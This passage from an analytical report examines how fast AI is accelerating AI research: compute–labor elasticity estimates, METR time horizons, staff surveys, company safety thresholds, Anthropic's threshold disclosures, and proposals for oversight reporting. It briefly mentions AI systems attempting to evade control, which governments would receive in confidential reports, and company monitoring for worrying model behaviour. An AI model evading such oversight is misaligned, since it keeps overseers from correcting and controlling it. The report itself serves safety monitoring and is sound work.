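Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by shifting their spending heavily toward chips, computing and labor are probably good substitutes. Using 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. They then repeated the analysis assuming that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Such experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10, effectively zero, which means that extra labor is useless without more large experiments.

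The data can't show which assumption is right, and they have other weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and the rest to experiments, which would make research compute nine times training compute. The larger elasticity also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough for a ceiling to appear, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing.

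Even without a ceiling, chips may have more weight than Greenblatt and Cotra assumed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025), gives chips a weight of about two thirds, which cuts the return to extra labor roughly threefold. With the remaining third on labor, doubling overall progress would require a nearly 16-fold researcher speedup.

Running AI agents also takes chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless the company's total supply of chips grows enough to compensate, running more agents leaves fewer chips for the experiments they propose.

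Anthropic may have avoided a bottleneck by adding chips. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more experiment compute, because each chip is then used to test better ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, methods improve 2.5 times as fast if researchers work 2.5 times as fast and have 2.5 times the chips they would otherwise have had. Overall progress then doubles, which would take a researcher speedup of 5.3 times with labor alone. Without the extra chips, the 2.5-times researcher speedup would raise the pace of overall progress by only 44%. This agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI directly accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of 80%.

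METR's findings are consistent with this explanation, since they rule out only faster growth in *training* compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't see how much it depends on a growing supply of chips.

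A company could measure the weights by randomly assigning extra staff to some research teams and extra chips to others. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that this would be expensive and suggested using AI labor instead of extra staff. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Large personal gains and a small overall one

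These formulas help explain why people inside AI companies can report large gains while their models improve only slightly faster. The invented researcher, who spends 40% of her time on coding, had a researcher speedup of 1.55 when AI tripled her coding speed. Under Greenblatt's formula, if all her colleagues gained as much and had no additional chips, methods would improve 1.27 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.18 times as fast. A capability index that had been rising by 15 points a year would rise by 17.7. The extra 2.7 points would be about half of the amount by which Mythos Preview alone exceeded Anthropic's earlier trend.

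Todd used similar reasoning in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in the spring of 2026. He estimated that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2, too little to explain Mythos Preview. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a similarly modest speedup for the year, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3.

A doubling leads to a very different picture of researchers' work. With equal weights on labor and chips, and no additional chips, METR's range for the pace of progress at Anthropic gives these results before diminishing returns:

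| Progress speedup | Researcher speedup if AI caused all of it |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 16 |

The task speedups of 0.84 to 1.22 in METR's trials don't contradict a researcher speedup of 6, since the models were much weaker and developers in the follow-up withheld some of the tasks on which AI helps most. But faster coding alone could hardly produce a speedup that large, because AI would have to make the invented researcher's coding nearly 100 times as fast for her to reach 6.3. So AI must also be doing a good deal of the planning and analysis, or other causes must account for part of the doubling.

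Epoch AI's tests and OpenAI's interviews suggest that models were still weak at choosing research questions in the autumn. A speedup of 6 to 10 from AI alone is therefore hard to accept without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5, based on the company's code output in the spring, would give a progress speedup of about 1.4. That is within METR's range for the autumn, and better models or more experiment compute could have raised it since then.

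## How early each measure gave warning

Companies have to decide when to tighten security and oversight long before anyone settles how well labor can replace chips. A measure helps with that decision only if it moves early enough to leave time for the response. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what Anthropic plans to do if AI dramatically speeds up its research. It would enter an "eyes on everything" state, recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or models. It would also carry out ambitious security research and systematically test whether its models behave as intended. If a company needs six months to prepare all this, even an accurate measure that moves four months before the danger arrives gives warning two months too late.

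A measure that gives early warning can still be useless if it raises too many false alarms. Managers who have slowed down twice for false alarms probably won't do it again. A good measure should also be hard to raise by training models for it, since otherwise scores may rise while real research goes on as before. Outsiders should be able to check it, because the company that would have to slow down has the most reason to interpret an ambiguous result as reassuring.

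### Thresholds at three companies

The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each include two thresholds for automated AI research. The thresholds in the table come from the Anthropic policy in force since July 2026, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Company | Threshold for AI-assisted research | Threshold for automated research |
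|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability progress doubles in pace, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase | A model could replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |
| Google DeepMind | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
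| OpenAI | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The companies would reach these thresholds at very different points. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of progress takes a researcher speedup of 5.3, while the fivefold pace in OpenAI's upper threshold takes about 34. OpenAI's lower threshold is much easier to reach. It is equivalent to giving every researcher an assistant, which roughly doubles the staff. In the survey OpenAI published in November, its staff already considered their agents as valuable as having about 67% more staff.

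The companies also accept different evidence. OpenAI starts with automated tests and follows up with closer study. It calls a superhuman research agent a leading indicator and faster development of new models a lagging one. Google DeepMind tests its models against an alert level set low enough to leave time before a model could reach the actual threshold. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google listed both thresholds as not reached in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch gave about a 30% chance that a crossing would be reported by late 2027.

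Anthropic can declare its first threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, so that one year brings what would take two at the baseline rate. Observing a doubling could take most of a year, during which the company would already be moving at the faster pace. Relying on expectations avoids this delay, but the decision then depends on forecasts that outsiders may not see.

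How close Anthropic is to its threshold also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it observed before AI contributed much. On its index, its recent pace is 1.8 times its earlier one, but only 1.1 times OpenAI's in 2024 and early 2025. If the fastest earlier progress includes other companies', Anthropic is far below its threshold.

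### Anthropic's path to its threshold

By June 2026, METR could no longer find the limits of Anthropic's best models with its own tests. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR judged the model a roughly on-trend advance that probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

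On August 14, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering its models up to July 15. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, says Anthropic seemed noticeably less convinced of that rating because its best tests had saturated. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

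The private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, a less clear-cut result. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. An estimate of 1.97 doesn't justify confidence either way, since such estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.1. METR's later estimate from the capability index had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

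On September 1, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model's ability to speed up research was in line with current trends. This offers limited reassurance, because if the trend since October 2025 is already twice as steep as before, one would expect a company that has crossed the threshold to produce a model on that trend.

Anthropic then revised its share-offering documents twice in about two weeks. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its assessment three days later, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

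On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) was less forgiving in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, where he titled his section on the finding "We Are Being Gaslit Here". A change of pace appears only across a series of models, so no test of one model can detect it.

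Warnings in investor filings are hard to judge because a company must disclose its risks, but a claim that its models may soon improve themselves could also attract buyers. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's November 2 filing, mentions this objection but suggests taking the warning seriously, given how much Claude had improved during the year. It also reports that Anthropic was considering changing its policy to keep people in control of developing its most advanced models.

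Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. If it did cross the threshold by mid-July, the public found out almost four months later. In that time, a company working at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in nearly eight months.

### Readings from mid-2025 to autumn 2026

The table shows the results for each kind of measure at three points in time. "Early 2026" means January to April. OpenAI's loss and success rates were private until November, so only its staff could have relied on them before then.

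| Measure | Mid-2025 | Early 2026 | Autumn 2026 | What a reader relying on it alone would have expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 2 to 3.6 hours | 12 hours | Up to 27 hours, on harder tasks | Agents soon doing days of coding, but no particular speedup |
| Human review | None of 15 pull requests fit to merge | Maintainers reject about half the patches that pass tests | No model at an employee's standard on Epoch AI's tasks | People still repairing or redoing most AI work |
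| Randomized trials | Task speedup of 0.84 | 1.04 to 1.22 | A newer model 1.8 times as fast as an older one on one task | Little or no speedup before November 2026 |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | 1.5 | 2, then about 4 | About 12, informally | A dramatic speedup by spring 2026 |
| Merged code per person at Anthropic | Starting to rise | 5.8 times the old level | 8 times, as of the second quarter | Researchers perhaps twice as productive by summer 2026 |
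| Unaided success of OpenAI's agents on two- to four-hour tasks | No data | 23% | 46% | Helpful but unreliable agents |
| Anthropic's capability index | No change of pace | 1.9 or 4.3 times the old pace, depending on where the new trend starts | 1.9 times | Nothing unusual until April 2026, then a possible doubling |
| OpenAI's loss | Nearly flat | Starts to fall about seven times as fast | Still falling fast | Stagnation in 2025, then a sudden acceleration |

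The time horizon rose first. METR published its exponential trend about 20 months before Anthropic declared its threshold met. But the trend was smooth, so no point on it stood out as a warning, and nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to a doubling of progress. Of the measures that estimate speedup directly, staff surveys gave the earliest warning. Their median reached 2x in November 2025, though most respondents were heavy users of Claude Code.

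The randomized trials were best designed to isolate cause and effect, but they were the slowest to give warning, and none has yet shown a clear speedup over working without AI. METR took months to collect each set of results while models kept improving, and developers withheld some of the tasks on which AI helped most.

A capability index shows faster research only after a delay. Epoch AI's intervals for two OpenAI models released seven months apart leave the gain between them uncertain by about 4 points. A company whose pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year would take about three months to get 4 points ahead of its old trend. If new ideas also take three to six months to reach a finished model, as the commenter dprkay guessed, an index can't show faster research until six to nine months after it begins, and ruling out a single jump takes even longer.

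Publication adds delay. OpenAI's loss broke from its old trend in February, but OpenAI did not publish the data until nine months later. It took eight months to publish its success rates for March. Anthropic was quicker, publishing its March survey in April and its first-quarter code counts in June.

Several of these measures would also have raised false alarms. The leading score on Epoch's public index began rising 2.3 times as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused the change. An alarm set to go off when the rate of increase doubled would have gone off then. Developers in METR's first trial reported a task speedup of about 1.25, although AI was slowing them down.

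Outsiders can also watch revenue, which is hard to fake and which companies can't raise by training for a test. In spring 2026, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. This acceleration could come at least partly from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company with revenue of 9 grows 3.5-fold every year and another with revenue of 1 grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

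### Forecasters' records

Most recorded forecasts of AI's effect on research in 2026 were too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Greenblatt's forecast isn't clearly wrong, because METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 and did not attribute all of the increase to AI. Davidson wrote that METR's assessment, taken at face value, showed a much larger speedup than he had expected.

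Greenblatt's forecast fits his guess that the researcher speedup in the spring was 1.55, which heavily discounted the staff's answer of 4. Another reader, in a discussion wunan started about a median self-reported speedup of 2 at Anthropic, "basically just" didn't believe the figure, citing METR's trial.

Developers in METR's trial overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5. This is a reason to distrust self-reported speedups, and it also gives a rough size for their error. The table divides the speedups that Anthropic's staff reported by 1.5 and converts the result with Greenblatt's formula.

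| Date | Reported speedup | Divided by 1.5 | Progress speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| March 2026 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| October 2026 | 12 | 8 | 2.4 |

A reader who made this correction in April would have expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of about 1.5, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's assessment in the autumn. The match is partly luck, since the correction comes from 16 open-source developers using older models and the formula ignores diminishing returns. The October figure is especially weak because, as Brinsa notes, it comes from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. Still, correcting the biased measure would have worked better here than ignoring it.

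In January 2026 Cotra made a more precise forecast, a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. She put an 80% chance on more than 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than 40. By March she thought the forecast was too low. METR measured 27 hours in November, but the tasks had changed, so that result can't be used to judge her forecast. A benchmark forecast can become impossible to score when the benchmark saturates, which is when people most want to know whether the forecast was right.

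*AI 2027*, whose forecasters relied heavily on time horizons, seems to have done comparatively well. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's estimate put Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, so even this unusually aggressive forecast was somewhat slow. That suggests benchmarks gave useful warning of the direction of events, even though they exaggerated what agents could do at work. But one scenario is thin evidence, and in a comparison with company records, Naam found that reliability had grown far more slowly than the forecasters had expected.

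### Scores as development targets

Benchmarks may give less warning now that automating research has become a goal in itself. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that one was a few years away. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to automate AI research.

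A company with this goal will train its models on tasks that resemble research, and their scores on research benchmarks will rise. The higher scores are an accurate warning if the training also makes the models better at real research, but a false alarm if it mostly teaches them to handle short tasks with a clear measure of success. The scores look the same in both cases, so the benchmark alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

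Gains are better evidence of general ability when they appear both on tasks that companies train for and on tasks they neglect. Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from twelve hours to about seven when METR left out its public tasks, and Epoch AI found no acceleration on a coding test with unusual conditions. But evaluators have to keep the neglected tasks private or obscure, and useful benchmarks usually become popular quickly.

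Targeting also shortens the lead time. Benchmarks used to give early warning because people needed months to learn what a model could do and build it into their work. A company that trains a model for its own research can use it at once, before outsiders test it. METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23, and they became public in November. METR (2026) thought the model was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to fully automate AI research.

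METR based the first of those judgments mainly on information from Anthropic and on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget. Companies can easily train models for tasks like making a training script faster. To assess Mythos 5.1 a few weeks earlier, METR (2026) had relied mostly on Anthropic's own data, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It ran only a few tests itself, over ten business days. One of them, Sunlight, has an agent do open-ended research and write a report, which is much harder to train for because no program can reliably grade the result.

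Companies can also raise some measures without training a model, by merging smaller changes, delegating easier tasks or surveying enthusiasts. A trial that times how long people take to reach a fixed result is harder to inflate, because the measure improves only if AI makes them faster. Grades that experts give to research designs or reports without knowing who wrote them are also harder to inflate. Both kinds of measure are among the slowest and most expensive to collect, so they suit occasional checks on the cheaper ones.

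### Proposals for company reporting

Chan and colleagues published their fourteen measures in March 2026, partly because there was little data on how automation affects oversight. Their central concept is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. This gap can grow even when the pace of progress is constant, and a capability index would not show that growth. For example, agents may produce more code than people can review, or researchers may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

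The proposal divides the work according to who can do it:

| Who | What they would track or build |
|---|---|
| Companies | Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research; how researchers spend their time; which decisions AI makes or influences; what agents have permission to do; staff numbers, use of chips and research spending |
| Governments | Confidential reporting on high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to evade control, use of chips and research spending |
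| Outside researchers | Public estimates of staff numbers and chip use; time-tracking software and standard survey questions |

The "capital share", one of the simpler measures, is the portion of research spending that goes to chips and other equipment instead of people. A company that spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on chips has a capital share of 75%. If it spends another billion on chips to run agents, the share rises to 80%, but a larger training run at the same price would raise it just as much. Tracking what the chips are used for would distinguish the two cases. OpenAI published a figure of this kind in July, when it reported that agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. The data on loss and success rates came out months later.

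METR (2026) made a similar request in its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, recommending that the company report other evidence that could serve as more of a leading indicator, in addition to better surveys. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to periodically assess each company as a whole, using information requested from it, instead of assessing one model at a time. That approach could catch an acceleration that tests of a single model miss, and METR used it to assess Anthropic a year later. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of metrics for future models, which are about as early as an indicator can be, and then redacted them.

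### Secrecy and cost

Anthropic objects that publishing such data could help other developers go faster. The argument is strong for details of how the company made its training more efficient, which a competitor could copy. It is much weaker for the share of code that people review or the number of decisions they leave to AI, because a competitor learns little from either about how to build a better model.

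For more sensitive measures, Chan and colleagues suggested telling only auditors or key officials, or publishing totals for the whole industry. Such totals can hide a large speedup at one company. If two companies keep their old pace and a third doubles its pace, the average speedup is only 1.33. Mowshowitz preferred to compel disclosure and endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. Lawmakers would then have the evidence, but the public would still rely on other people's interpretation of it.

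The effort required is a smaller obstacle for some measures than for others. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. Repeating it every quarter would take about two person-years a year per company, plus the time of the staff who answer questions. That is very little for companies of this size. Chan and colleagues expected that randomized trials, and reviews of how well past oversight had worked, would take far more effort.

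An eleven-week assessment is also slow compared with how fast models improve. At METR's latest doubling time, their time horizon grows by about 60% in that period. Companies already keep records of staff numbers, chip use and agents' permissions, so an auditor with standing access could check these every week and save the longer investigation for when they change.
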